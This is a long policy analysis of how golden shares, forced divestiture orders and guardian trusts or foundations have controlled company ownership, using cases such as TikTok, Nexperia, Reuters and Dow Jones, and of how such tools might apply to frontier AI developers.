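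Golden shares with an expiry date might provide better evidence. Enterprise Oil's, for example, was due to last five years, while Britoil's had no time limit. If takeover bids were common soon after such shares expired but rare before, that would be good evidence that the shares had deterred bidders. Ministry files could also show how often companies asked privately about a deal and dropped it because officials disapproved.

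### Writing one for an AI developer

A government could ask for a golden share in an AI developer with two vetoes, one over sending model weights abroad and one over releasing a model before safety tests are complete. The veto in Rolls-Royce's golden share covers the disposal of a material part of the business, but an AI developer can license its weights to a foreign company and still own them. The developer's charter would therefore have to cover copies and licences. It would also need a way to update the definition of a dangerous model without a new negotiation each time.

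The government would also need advance notice of a release. BAE's golden shareholder is entitled to notice of shareholders' meetings, but shareholders do not vote on product launches. A director like Shapiro would see the board's papers, but executives may approve a release before the board discusses it. The charter could require the developer to notify the government and then wait a set number of days, and it would have to specify what happens if the government does not reply. Rolls-Royce can go ahead with some changes to its articles if it hears nothing for 20 business days. That favours the company, and an AI developer would probably insist on a similar rule with a shorter deadline. An understaffed agency could then miss the deadline and lose its veto over the release.

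Once the share is in the charter, the developer and its investors would find it very hard to remove. This is the share's main advantage over a contract that expires, and the share restricts founders as well as foreign buyers. But the government can choose to give it up. BAE's articles let the minister hand the share back at any time, and Ridley gave up Jaguar's protection without anyone asking him to. A developer that wanted to get rid of its golden share would therefore do better to lobby the government than to try to remove the share against the government's wishes.

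The hardest question is whether officials would use the veto. In Britain, ministers gave way when they wanted BP's investment or thought a company needed a richer owner. A government that wants its country to lead in AI would have similar reasons to approve a risky release. It might also use the veto for another purpose, as Portugal did. For example, it could punish a developer whose model criticised the president. Belgium's rules offer some protection against such abuse, because a company can ask a judge whether the government had proper grounds for a veto. They help less when the government has good grounds for a veto but chooses not to use it.

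## Does forced divestiture move control to new hands?

A golden share lets a government refuse a buyer, while forced divestiture requires an unwanted owner to sell a company it already has. The government usually has a say in who buys the company. Orders to sell are rare, and no government has yet used one against the owner of a frontier AI developer.

### How a government orders a sale

The US process starts with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). Foreign buyers can usually choose whether to notify the committee of a deal, but it can open a case years later if they don't. A full review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add 45 more, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances. If the committee cannot agree on safeguards with the buyer, it can refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide.

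The president can order a sale if there is credible evidence that the foreign owner might harm national security and if other laws don't give enough protection. Courts cannot review that judgment. Few cases reach the president, because most companies withdraw or agree to sell once they learn what CFIUS will recommend. Since a 2018 reform, the committee can also review some stakes too small to give control, if the company has sensitive technology or data and the investor gets a board seat, inside technical information or a say in important decisions. A foreign state fund's stake in an AI developer could well qualify for review.

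Owners do have some procedural rights. In 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese citizens, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. CFIUS restricted its access to the sites, and President Obama then ordered it to sell them. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments, et al* (2014), the D.C. Circuit held that the president had taken Ralls' property without due process, and that Ralls had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. As Wakeman pointed out in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (2014), this was the first time a federal court had considered what due process requires of CFIUS. But the court did not question the president's power to order the sale, and the government can still withhold classified evidence. Ralls settled in 2015.

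Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 requires buyers to notify the government before they take more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can also review other deals up to five years after completion. Unlike CFIUS, they can act against British buyers as well as foreign ones.

The Netherlands has had a general investment screening law since 2023, but it covers only deals made after September 2020. Dutch ministers can also use a 1952 law on the supply of essential goods to give a company orders without making its owner sell. The Enterprise Chamber, a commercial court in Amsterdam, can suspend directors and transfer a shareholder's votes to a trustee if it suspects serious mismanagement.

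### Grindr and Newport Wafer Fab

The Chinese gaming company Beijing Kunlun Tech bought 61.5% of the American dating app Grindr for $93 million in 2016, and the rest for $152 million by early 2018. Kunlun did not notify CFIUS. Grindr held its users' locations, private messages and in some cases HIV status, which a foreign intelligence service could use for blackmail. Reuters reported that Kunlun had given engineers in Beijing access to personal data on millions of Americans.

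CFIUS told Kunlun in 2019 that its ownership of Grindr was a security risk, and in May Kunlun agreed to sell by the end of June 2020. It also promised to keep sensitive user data out of China until the sale. In March 2020 it agreed to sell its 98.6% stake to San Vicente Acquisition, a group of US-based investors, for about $608 million, and the sale closed in June. Kunlun kept no shares and made a large profit.

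Kunlun's sale of Grindr was about as straightforward as a forced sale can be, because Grindr was already an American company with its own product and did not need Kunlun's technology to run the app. But the sale could not recover any data copied in the previous four years.

Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales, also changed hands completely. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by China's Wingtech, held 14% of the company and bought the other 86% in July 2021 for a reported £63 million. The British government called in the deal under its new act in May 2022, and in November the business secretary, Grant Shapps, ordered Nexperia to sell at least the 86%. One reason was that the factory might one day make compound semiconductors, a more specialised kind of chip that it was not making at the time, and the government did not want the know-how to go abroad. Another was that Nexperia could use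 the site to get access to expertise at neighbouring companies.

Nexperia sold the whole factory to Vishay, an American chipmaker, for $177 million in a deal that closed in March 2024. The price was more than twice what Nexperia had reportedly paid, although it had also spent money on equipment. The government removed the Chinese owner, but the sale came 32 months after the purchase, and control passed to another foreign company rather than a British one.

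### TikTok

ByteDance, the Chinese company that built TikTok, entered the American market by buying the video app musical.ly in 2017. The purchase brought it 80 million monthly users in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok and China's Digital Platforms* (2026). Officials feared that the Chinese government could demand data on these users or influence what they saw. China owns 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary and has a seat on its board.

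In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US operations. That month China put export controls on social media algorithms, so ByteDance would need Beijing's permission to sell the software that chooses which videos people see. The sale did not happen, and courts blocked separate orders that would have restricted the app.

ByteDance then tried to keep TikTok by offering a security plan, Project Texas. According to Fortune (2026), the plan would have stored American data in the United States with the software company Oracle, set up an independent board and let US officials examine TikTok's code. The government did not trust the plan, partly because there was so much code to review. A Justice Department official estimated that TikTok's algorithms contained two billion lines of code and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years. The official said that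 even a full review could not show that ByteDance would use the app's features only for ordinary business.

Congress passed a law in April 2024 that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok, or app stores and hosting companies would have to stop serving it. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. Under the law, a sale had to end a foreign adversary's control of the app, and the ownership part of that test required ByteDance's stake to be below 20%. The sale also had to rule out "any operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

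Trump returned to office the day after the deadline and repeatedly put off enforcement for a year. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a deal was well under way. Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters to Apple, Google, Oracle and others promising not to enforce the law. In *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, Rozenshtein (2025) saw this as a president nullifying an act of Congress.

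ByteDance and the new investors signed a deal for TikTok's US operations in December 2025 and closed it on 22 January 2026. Çelebi (2026), in *Oracle and Silver Lake lead $14 billion rescue of TikTok US operations*, put its value at $14 billion. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX each took 15% of a new joint venture. ByteDance kept 19.9%, which makes it the largest single shareholder (Trivium China, *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation*, 2026). Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors would hold nearly another third, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

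So ByteDance and companies that profit when it does well own roughly half the venture. Many of these investors are American, and there is no sign that they take orders from Beijing. But they have little reason to challenge ByteDance over the licence. One of them, Susquehanna, has an executive on the board.

The venture's own announcement, published by Silver Lake as *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, and the Congressional Research Service's account show how the two sides divided the business.

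| Part of the business | The joint venture | ByteDance and TikTok's global business |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Six of seven directors | One director, TikTok's chief executive |
| American users' data | Controls it, in Oracle's US cloud | No direct access |
| Recommendation algorithm | Uses a licensed copy and retrains it on American data | ByteDance owns the intellectual property |
| Content moderation | Makes the decisions | No stated role |
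| Advertising, marketing and e-commerce | No stated role | Manage these activities |
| Links to the worldwide app | No stated role | Manage them |

The case that control has moved is strongest for the data. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that a minority shareholder could not undo security rules set by the board's majority. It concluded that federal employees could use TikTok on government phones again, and the White House budget office lifted the ban in August (Vought, *Rescission of M-23-13*, 2026).

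The opinion is weaker evidence than it looks. Its account of the safeguards comes from a letter by the venture's own general counsel, and the opinion states that different facts could change its conclusion. It also interprets the earlier ban on government devices, which did not require deciding whether licensing the algorithm was an operational relationship.

In a letter to the TikTok venture, Senator Edward Markey (2026) wrote that the deal violated the spirit of the law, "if not the letter". Markey had opposed the law and wanted to keep TikTok online, so his criticism is harder to dismiss as hostility to the app. He pointed out that the new owners have to review the same enormous body of code that made Project Texas hard to trust. He also warned that if ByteDance sent an urgent security fix with something harmful hidden in it, the venture would have to either install the fix before checking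 it properly or leave its users exposed during the check.

Retraining helps because it changes what the algorithm has learned about which videos to recommend, but it doesn't necessarily change the surrounding code. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a hard line on China, argued in FDD (2026) that ByteDance's control of the source code might still let it manipulate what people see.

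The new ownership structure has one advantage over Project Texas. The people checking the code now work for a company that ByteDance does not control, so they can refuse an update without asking ByteDance, though nobody outside the venture knows whether they have ever refused one.

### Nexperia

Dutch authorities took control of Nexperia away from its Chinese owner without making the owner sell any shares. This started a dispute over who runs the company's factories, which is still going on.

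By 2019 Wingtech had bought Nexperia, which makes cheap, basic chips that almost every car needs. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the 1952 law for the first time and gained the power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. He feared that its owner was moving technology and production out of Europe. Nexperia's other managers had complained that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder, made it order far more silicon wafers than it needed from a Shanghai company he owned. On 1 October the Enterprise Chamber suspended him. Within a week it had also put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under a trustee and appointed an outside director with the deciding vote.

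China answered on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but sent about 70% of them to China to be made into finished chips. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff that they did not have to follow orders from the Dutch head office. The head office then stopped sending wafers to its main Chinese plant, in Dongguan.

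After talks between Trump and Xi Jinping, China began to allow exports for civilian use. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. But the court kept its own measures in place, and in February 2026 it ordered a full investigation of the company.

Since then, each side has used its own country's courts. By the end of August 2026, a court in Dongguan had frozen assets worth 2.14 billion yuan and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to the state-run Global Times (*Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia replied that its daily operations would continue (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan, about $1.1 billion, in damages (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech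 and three others for allegedly building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

The Enterprise Chamber imposed new restrictions on 11 November 2026. It ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. Its shares had fallen more than 70% over the year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*.

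Wingtech has lost control of the Dutch head office, which has itself lost much of its control over the Chinese factories. A formal sale would probably have run into the same problem, because a Dutch court can decide who votes the shares in a Dutch company but can't enforce its rulings at a plant in Dongguan.

### Manus and the FTX shares

China has itself forced an American company, Meta, to give up an AI business, Manus, which makes an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. In 2025, Manus's parent company raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, closed its offices in Beijing and Wuhan, and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought Manus that December for more than $2 billion.

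China's planning agency reviewed Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered Meta to undo it in spring 2026. *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day of the sale (ChinaTechNews, *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026). By September, the founders were running Manus independently again. Its ownership was still unsettled, and there was talk of the Chinese company Tencent becoming the largest shareholder (China Money Network, *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal*, 2026).

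Neither company was based in China, but Manus's founders are Chinese and Meta earns billions from Chinese advertisers, so both had reasons to obey. The order also came only a few months after Meta bought Manus, while the founders were still there to take it back. But Meta's engineers had already had time to learn how the product worked, and deleting users' files would not remove that knowledge.

The bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX also had to sell Anthropic shares, but to repay creditors rather than because a government objected to the owner. In March 2024 the estate agreed to sell two-thirds of its stake, 29.5 million shares, to 24 buyers for $884 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. ATIC, an Abu Dhabi fund, took more than half of those shares for $500 million. CNBC reported at the time that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers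 on national security grounds.

The shares had no votes, so the sale could not give anybody control of Anthropic. It does show that a developer can influence who buys a stake even when the seller has to sell. Who ends up with the stake then depends heavily on which buyers the developer will accept, since Anthropic turned away one Gulf state's money and accepted another's.

### What a sale cannot undo

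Unlike a factory, an AI model may stay with its old owner after a sale, because the old owner can keep a copy. Anyone who copied the weights while they had access could go on running the model, train it further or sell access to it. A buyer can demand a promise to delete all copies, but nobody can inspect every disk in another country. The copy would lose commercial value as better models came out, but those models wouldn't make it less dangerous if it could help somebody build a weapon.

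The people who know how to build the next model may be worth more than the weights. A government that forces a shareholder to sell cannot make researchers work for the new owner. OpenAI and Anthropic are in California, where the law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If staff dislike the buyer, the old owner or a rival could hire them within weeks.

After a sale, a company may also still depend on technology it doesn't own. TikTok's new owners depend on a licence from ByteDance, and Nexperia depended on Chinese plants. An AI developer might depend on its former owner for chips, data centres or training software. If so, the order to sell would also have to deal with the contracts for these, as the US Department of Transportation did when it made sure Virgin America could fly under another name.

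### Who could buy a trillion-dollar developer?

Grindr, Newport and TikTok were all small enough for a group of private investors or a medium-sized company to buy. If the owner of 60% of a trillion-dollar developer had to sell, the stake would cost $600 billion, more than 40 times the reported value of the TikTok deal.

The largest technology companies could pay with their own shares, as SpaceX did when it bought xAI at a valuation of about $250 billion, but the unwanted owner would then hold a stake in the buyer. Several of these companies also build competing models or supply developers with chips and computing power, so selling to one of them would concentrate the industry further. Large foreign state funds have the money, but replacing one foreign state with another may not be much of an improvement. The US government could borrow enough to buy the stake, but it would then be the controlling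 owner.

Selling the shares to the public over several years would avoid the need for a single rich buyer. But the existing board and executives would probably stay in control, as in the earlier example of sixty small buyers. That would be good if they were loyal to the developer's original purpose, but bad if the old owner had picked them.

Forcing the sale of a small stake would be much easier, and is the more likely case. No foreign owner holds a majority of OpenAI or Anthropic, so an order would probably concern a state fund with a few per cent. A 3% stake in a trillion-dollar company would cost $30 billion, the size of Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. The government could find buyers for that, but the sale would do little to change who steered the company, because a fund with 3% would not have been steering it through its shares.

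### What an order can achieve

Forced divestiture is one of the few tools here that can remove an owner completely. Once a sale has closed, the old owner can't easily get its votes back, and a new foreign buyer would face a new review. It is more durable than a cap that shareholders can repeal or a security agreement that expires.

Forced divestiture has a limited reach. CFIUS can act only against foreigners, so it offers no protection from an American founder or investor. US competition law can also force sales, but only to remedy harm to competition. A divestiture order covers shares and any contracts the government thinks to include, but not factories, staff or copies abroad.

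Governments have also been slow to find out about risky stakes. The United States acted on Grindr three years after Kunlun first invested, and took almost as long to act on musical.ly. In three years a frontier developer can train several generations of models. A government would have to know about a risky stake before the investor got access to the model weights, so reviewing investments in advance is far more useful than ordering sales afterwards.

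When the target was popular or had a powerful state behind it, the biggest obstacle to forced divestiture has been the government's unwillingness to see it through. Britain made Nexperia sell its factory in Wales without much trouble. But the Dutch minister who intervened at Nexperia backed off once car plants began to halt production, and Trump ignored the deadline for TikTok's sale that Congress had set and the Supreme Court had upheld. A president who can choose when to enforce a sale and which buyers are acceptable also has a lot of power over those buyers. If the company were an AI developer, its home government could use an order meant to remove a foreign state's control to put its own friends in charge.

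Of the four cases, control clearly moved at Grindr and Newport, where the company could run without its old owner. At Nexperia, control split between the operations inside and outside China. At TikTok, ByteDance has lost formal control, but it's too early to say who really controls the algorithm.

### What would settle the question at TikTok

The licence terms would help most in judging whether control has moved. Markey asked whether ByteDance had handed over a copy once or would keep supplying and monitoring the code. If it was a single transfer that ByteDance cannot cancel, the new owners could in time develop the algorithm independently. If ByteDance keeps sending updates and can end the licence, it can threaten to cripple the app in any dispute.

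The venture's records should also show how it treats ByteDance's updates. A history of delays, rejections and changes would be good evidence of independence, especially if some of them cost the venture money. Installing nearly every update within a few days would be a bad sign, because nobody can review that much code so quickly. A tougher test would be to run the American app for six months without any help from ByteDance. If users noticed no difference, the licence would not give ByteDance much power.

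Outside researchers could test for manipulation by setting up matching accounts on the American and international versions and comparing how often each recommends videos on subjects that matter to Beijing, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. A difference would not prove who caused it, since the two audiences watch different things. But if the American feed suddenly changed after a ByteDance update, with no change in what people were posting or watching, the venture would need to explain why.

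Little of this information is public. In July a congressional aide said the venture's chief security officer would testify in September (Rozen, 2026, *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House*). The company later pulled out. It has now agreed to a public round table with a House committee on 15 December, where members plan to ask about Chinese influence over the algorithm (Kommersant, 2026).

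## Can a private trust or foundation hold a company to its purpose?

Governments use golden shares and forced sales to protect a country. Some founders and departing owners have instead tried to protect a company's purpose after they leave by giving powers over the company to a guardian, meaning a trust, foundation or committee. Some guardians hold enough votes to choose the board. Others own almost none of the company and can only veto certain decisions, such as a takeover or the dismissal of an editor. Unlike CFIUS, a guardian can restrain a domestic investor or founder.

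Several of the best-documented guardians are at news publishers, where people feared that a new owner would dictate the coverage.

### The Reuters Founders Share

Reuters adopted five Trust Principles in 1941. The first is that it must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group or faction". Others protect its independence and freedom from bias, and the last requires it to keep expanding to remain a leading news service. When Reuters went public in 1984, it gave a single special share to a new body, the Reuters Founders Share Company, whose directors are known as trustees.

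Thomson and Reuters' *Recommended Transaction* describes two levels of safeguards. Nobody could hold 15% or more of the shares, and the Reuters board had to enforce this limit in much the same way as BAE's does. If anyone gained or sought control of 30% of the votes, the trustees could cast as many votes as they needed to pass or defeat any shareholder resolution. They could therefore have outvoted even a bidder with 60% of the shares.

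The trustees seem to have used the 15% limit once. Their chairman, the former Danish foreign minister Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, told the story in *Principles and power*, an interview on The Baron, a website edited by a former Reuters journalist. He had heard it second-hand, from his predecessor. Around the time of the flotation, Rupert Murdoch, then a Reuters director, built up a stake of more than 15%. The trustees told him to sell the excess or they would sell it for him, and he sold it.

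### The Thomson family's exemption

In May 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson agreed to buy Reuters for about £8.7 billion. The Thomson family's investment company, Woodbridge, would own about 53% of the combined business. The trustees could have stopped the deal, but they supported it and agreed to exempt Woodbridge from both limits as long as the family controlled it. Unions accused Reuters of "riding a coach and horses through the trust's principles", as Press Gazette's *Reuters accused of betraying principles* (2007) reported.

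Ellemann-Jensen defended the sale to Thomson by arguing that Reuters could no longer afford to follow its last principle. At his first meeting as a trustee, he had admired the French Impressionist paintings on the board's floor. The paintings were gone by the next meeting, and the building was gone by the one after that. If the trustees had refused Thomson, he said, Reuters would have continued "down the drain". In a letter quoted in The Baron's *Trust Principles chief* (2013), David Ure, a former Reuters executive director, denied that the sale was a rescue, though he thought it might well have been right.

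Whoever is right about the finances, the trustees used one principle to justify setting aside another. If an AI developer's charter required it both to stay at the frontier and to be careful, its guardian could use the first requirement to justify setting aside the second whenever caution made it harder to stay at the frontier.

In return, Woodbridge must tell the trustees its voting plans before any shareholder vote. If they think the planned vote would breach the principles and the two sides cannot agree, the meeting has to wait for binding international arbitration. The company must also consult the trustees' chairman before it appoints or removes the editor-in-chief.

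But the trustees have irrevocably approved Woodbridge for as long as the Thomson family controls it, so their overriding votes now work only against other buyers. The trustees would regain their full powers if Woodbridge's votes fell below 35% or the family lost control of it. According to a Thomson Reuters securities filing, the holdings of Woodbridge and the family stand at 70.56%.

### Did the principles survive?

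Reuters does not seem free of "any one interest" when one family owns 70% of its parent. The wording of the first principle has also become narrower. In 2013 The Baron quoted it as applying to the whole Thomson Reuters group, but in Thomson Reuters' *Annual Report 2025* it applies only to Reuters, the news business.

The other four principles are better protected, at least legally. Under a December 2020 agreement, the company needs the trustees' written consent to sell Reuters, and Reuters must stay a separate unit. It must also reinvest the licence fees it receives under its news contract with the London Stock Exchange Group. This requirement addresses the weakness that led the trustees to accept Thomson, since a news agency with a protected income has less need of a rich buyer.

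It is less clear how much the trustees do from day to day. They meet at least twice a year and receive reports from the company. Ellemann-Jensen said in The Baron's *Trust Principles 'alive and well and kicking'* (2014) that they were not a committee for judging complaints. A critic in The Baron's *Are the trustees doing their job* wondered whether they had been "out for a very long lunch", and could not understand how they had accepted sponsored content and a contract with Red Bull. The critic's complaints concern commercial pressure, not the Thomson family giving orders to reporters. The family may simply have behaved well, in which case we can learn little from the record about what the trustees could do if a later generation behaved badly.

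### The Economist

No shareholder or group acting together can cast more than 20% of the votes at The Economist, according to The News' *Canadian billionaire buys 300m stake in The Economist*. The limit applies even to the largest owner, the Agnelli family's investment company Exor, which has 34.7% of the economic rights but 20% of the votes, according to Exor's *The Economist*. When the Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith bought the Rothschild family's stake, he gained a say in choosing directors but became subject to the same limit.

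The Economist also has trustees, who must consent to certain corporate decisions. According to BriefGlance's *A New Guardian for The Economist*, they have the final say over appointing and removing the editor. The cap and the trustees make up for each other's weaknesses. An owner with 20% of the votes might still persuade the other directors to remove an editor, but the trustees could refuse. If the trustees became complacent, the cap would still prevent any single owner from taking over the company.

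This is probably the best designed of the news guardians, but it has faced a less severe test than the one at Reuters. The Economist Group was making an operating profit of about £48 million when Smith bought in, so its trustees did not have to choose between accepting a rich owner and letting the company decline.

### The Times

Murdoch already owned two British newspapers when he bid for The Times and The Sunday Times. On 21 January 1981 he promised to protect their editorial independence. The committee that approved these promises included three of the papers' independent directors and both editors, one of whom was Harold Evans, according to a statement by Times Newspapers (1981). The government made editorial independence a condition of the sale. Murdoch needed the approval of a majority of the independent national directors to dismiss an editor. There were to be six of these directors,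 and nobody could join or leave the group without the approval of most of its members, according to the UK government's *Annex A Times Undertakings*.

Murdoch made Evans editor of The Times and forced him out in March 1982. *Cross Words*, in the London Review of Books, quotes an account in which the chairman asked Evans to resign and named a successor. Evans stayed for a few days, insisting that he was not resigning, and then resigned. Because he had not technically been dismissed, the independent directors had no dismissal to approve, and the company asked them only to approve his successor.

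The minister responsible, John Biffen, told Parliament that the matter was for the independent directors and that Evans had been "under no obligation to resign" (Hansard (1982)). An opposition MP called the episode Murdoch's second breach, after a transfer of the newspapers' titles that he had had to reverse. It is much easier to transfer a title back than to put an editor back in charge of a newsroom after the owner has publicly lost confidence in him.

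Thirty years later, Murdoch told an inquiry into the British press that he had sacked Evans (Ponsford 2012, *Sir Harold Evans*). Evans contradicted Murdoch's account. But if Murdoch did sack him, the directors should have had a vote.

The protections formally lasted for another four decades. In 2019 the government replaced the original conditions with new undertakings, which required the independent directors to report on whether the company was complying. In February 2021 Murdoch's company asked for a full release, and the independent directors supported the request. Their letter in *Annex C Letters from Editors and INDs*, signed by Likierman, called the undertakings "no longer relevant" and recommended writing editorial independence into the editors' contracts. That would protect an editor who was willing to sue, but Evans had a stronger guarantee than a contract and still left. The government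 released the company in February 2022 and the six directors left, as Press Gazette's *Directors purge Times and Sunday Times after Murdoch legal undertakings end* reported.

### Dow Jones

The Bancroft family had similar worries in 2007, when it sold Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, to Murdoch's News Corp. It insisted on a special committee of five outsiders. The company needed the committee's approval to hire or remove three top editors, and the committee could go to court to enforce its decisions, according to Article & Journal Resources' *Meet the Editorial Committee* (2007). Members had a right of access to all of the company's books, records and staff, and were each paid $100,000 a year.

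Marcus Brauchli, the Journal's managing editor, resigned on 22 April 2008, less than five months after News Corp took over. The committee heard about it only afterwards. Its members complained that this broke "the letter and the spirit of the agreement", according to a Journal report quoted by Talking Biz News. Poynter (2011) recounts that they then decided there was no practical way to "unresign" Brauchli.

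The committee still had a veto over the next editor. News Corp wanted Robert Thomson, the Journal's publisher and a former editor of The Times, who had helped to arrange Brauchli's departure. According to WARC, the committee ruled that the process had been unacceptable but that editorial integrity had not been at stake, and it called Thomson an "excellent choice". Les Hinton, the Dow Jones chief executive, apologised. News Corp had broken the agreement but still got the editor it wanted, without penalty.

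The committee may have believed that Thomson would be a good editor. But a guardian that approves the owner's candidate after a breach teaches the owner that breaches have few consequences. The committee could have refused to consider anyone for three months, or insisted on interviewing Brauchli and other candidates first.

### The Hershey Trust

The chocolate maker Milton Hershey left control of his company to a charitable trust for a school for orphans. In July 2002 the trustees announced they would sell their controlling stake and spread the money across other investments. Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, opposed the sale because it would harm the local community, and won a preliminary injunction. The trustees dropped the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

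Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. They used an event study, which compares a share's movement after a piece of news with the movement expected from the market as a whole, and attributes the difference to the news. Part of the loss fell on the trust, and therefore on the school. Klick and Sitkoff conclude that society as a whole was worse off. A loss of $2.7 billion is a lot to accept for keeping a factory open, but share prices don't fully support this conclusion because they leave out what a new owner's factory closures might have cost the town.

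The attorney general was a much more forceful outside enforcer than Biffen had been at The Times, but it is less clear that he was enforcing the trust's purpose. He argued in court that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* objects that this turned trust law upside down, since Hershey had put the orphans first and had himself considered selling the company more than once. The attorney general protected the trust's purpose if that was to keep a chocolate company in its home town, but if it was to educate orphans, he may have overruled the people who were serving it.

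State attorneys general also supervise charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The Hershey case suggests that an elected official will act when many voters care, perhaps to serve those voters' purposes instead of the founder's.

### Danish foundations

Denmark has enough guardians for a statistical comparison of how they usually perform, which individual cases can't show. These guardians are industrial foundations, independent nonprofits that own a business and whose main goal is to preserve it. Such foundations own many companies in northern Europe, and their charters typically require them to keep the company for the long run.

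*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with companies that had other kinds of owners. The foundations kept their stakes longer than other owners did. Their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less, scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour and were more likely to survive.

The results show that a foundation can keep control of a company for a very long time. They are much weaker evidence that foundation ownership makes companies last. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, so businesses that fail early rarely enter the foundation-owned group. Founders who make such gifts may also be unusually patient, and might have borrowed little under any form of ownership. Some want to save tax or avoid a family quarrel, and these motives tend to arise when a company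 is already valuable.

The ownership arrangement itself also partly explains why foundation-owned companies survive. A foundation whose charter requires it to keep the company will turn down takeover bids that other owners would accept, so fewer of these companies are absorbed by larger ones. They also replace managers less often, which could be a sign of patience or of tolerance for bad managers.

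A better test would compare foundation-owned companies with companies whose founders had decided to set up a foundation but were prevented by something unrelated to the business, such as a sudden death or a change in tax law. If the second group did just as well, foundation ownership would explain little of the first group's success. The funding is another reason for some caution, because the researchers disclosed in a *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations had helped pay for the project, including the one that controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

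Preserving a company is also easier than restraining it. A Danish foundation and the company's managers both want the business to continue, but the guardian of an AI developer might have to demand something that hurts the business, such as a six-month delay to a model that customers are waiting for. The Danish data provide almost no evidence of how often foundations make such demands.

### Why some guardians held and others failed

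A veto over appointments is not enough. The independent directors at The Times and the committee at Dow Jones had more formal power over editors than the Reuters trustees, who are only consulted. Both bodies lost the editor they were supposed to protect and accepted the owner's replacement. A guardian that elects the company's directors is in a stronger position, because it can replace people who withhold information from it. The Danish foundations have this power, as does the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board.

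The Reuters trustees can learn of a breach more easily than the Dow Jones committee could, because of what they guard. A stake of more than 15% leaves records, and Woodbridge has to announce its votes in advance, whereas an owner can pressure an editor in a private conversation. The Dow Jones committee could have read any company document, but it had no reason to look until Brauchli had left. A duty to warn the guardian beforehand is therefore more useful than a general right of access, provided that breaking it carries a penalty.

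A lack of money does not obviously explain either failure. The Dow Jones committee was well paid and had a right to sue. Money would matter more in a long dispute. If the Reuters trustees took Woodbridge to arbitration, they would face one of the richest families in Canada and would need lawyers whose fees Thomson Reuters could not cut off partway through. An endowment given to the guardian at the start would therefore be safer than an annual budget from the company.

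Outside enforcers have a mixed record. When directors at The Times were bypassed, the minister, Biffen, sent the problem back to them. His government had allowed the sale, and Murdoch had met Margaret Thatcher secretly in January 1981 to discuss the bid, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1981*. At Hershey, the attorney general had the support of the state's lawyers and a court. A minister who depends on an owner's goodwill is a poor enforcer, and an arbitrator or judge is probably better.

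Outsiders would also struggle to prove that the Reuters trustees had neglected their duty. The 1984 constitution of the Reuters Founders Share Company requires the trustees to use their powers so that the principles are followed "in the opinion of the Company", which means in the trustees' own opinion.

Of the four tests, the guardians failed more often on willingness than on information. The Reuters trustees agreed to the exemption, the directors of The Times endorsed their own abolition, the Hershey trustees wanted to sell, and Britain willingly gave up its protection of Jaguar. Reach and durability were not the main problem. The guardians' powers covered the decisions that mattered, apart from the gap for resignations, and owners did not manage to strip those powers away by force.

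How a guardian chooses its members may help with this problem but doesn't solve it. Reuters has taken more care than most. Two members of the committee that nominates its trustees are appointed in consultation with the European Court of Human Rights, the company's board has only one seat on that committee, and no trustee may now serve for more than nine years. These rules keep the company from filling the trust with friends, but they don't make distinguished trustees with other jobs eager to confront the company.

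### Resignations at an AI developer

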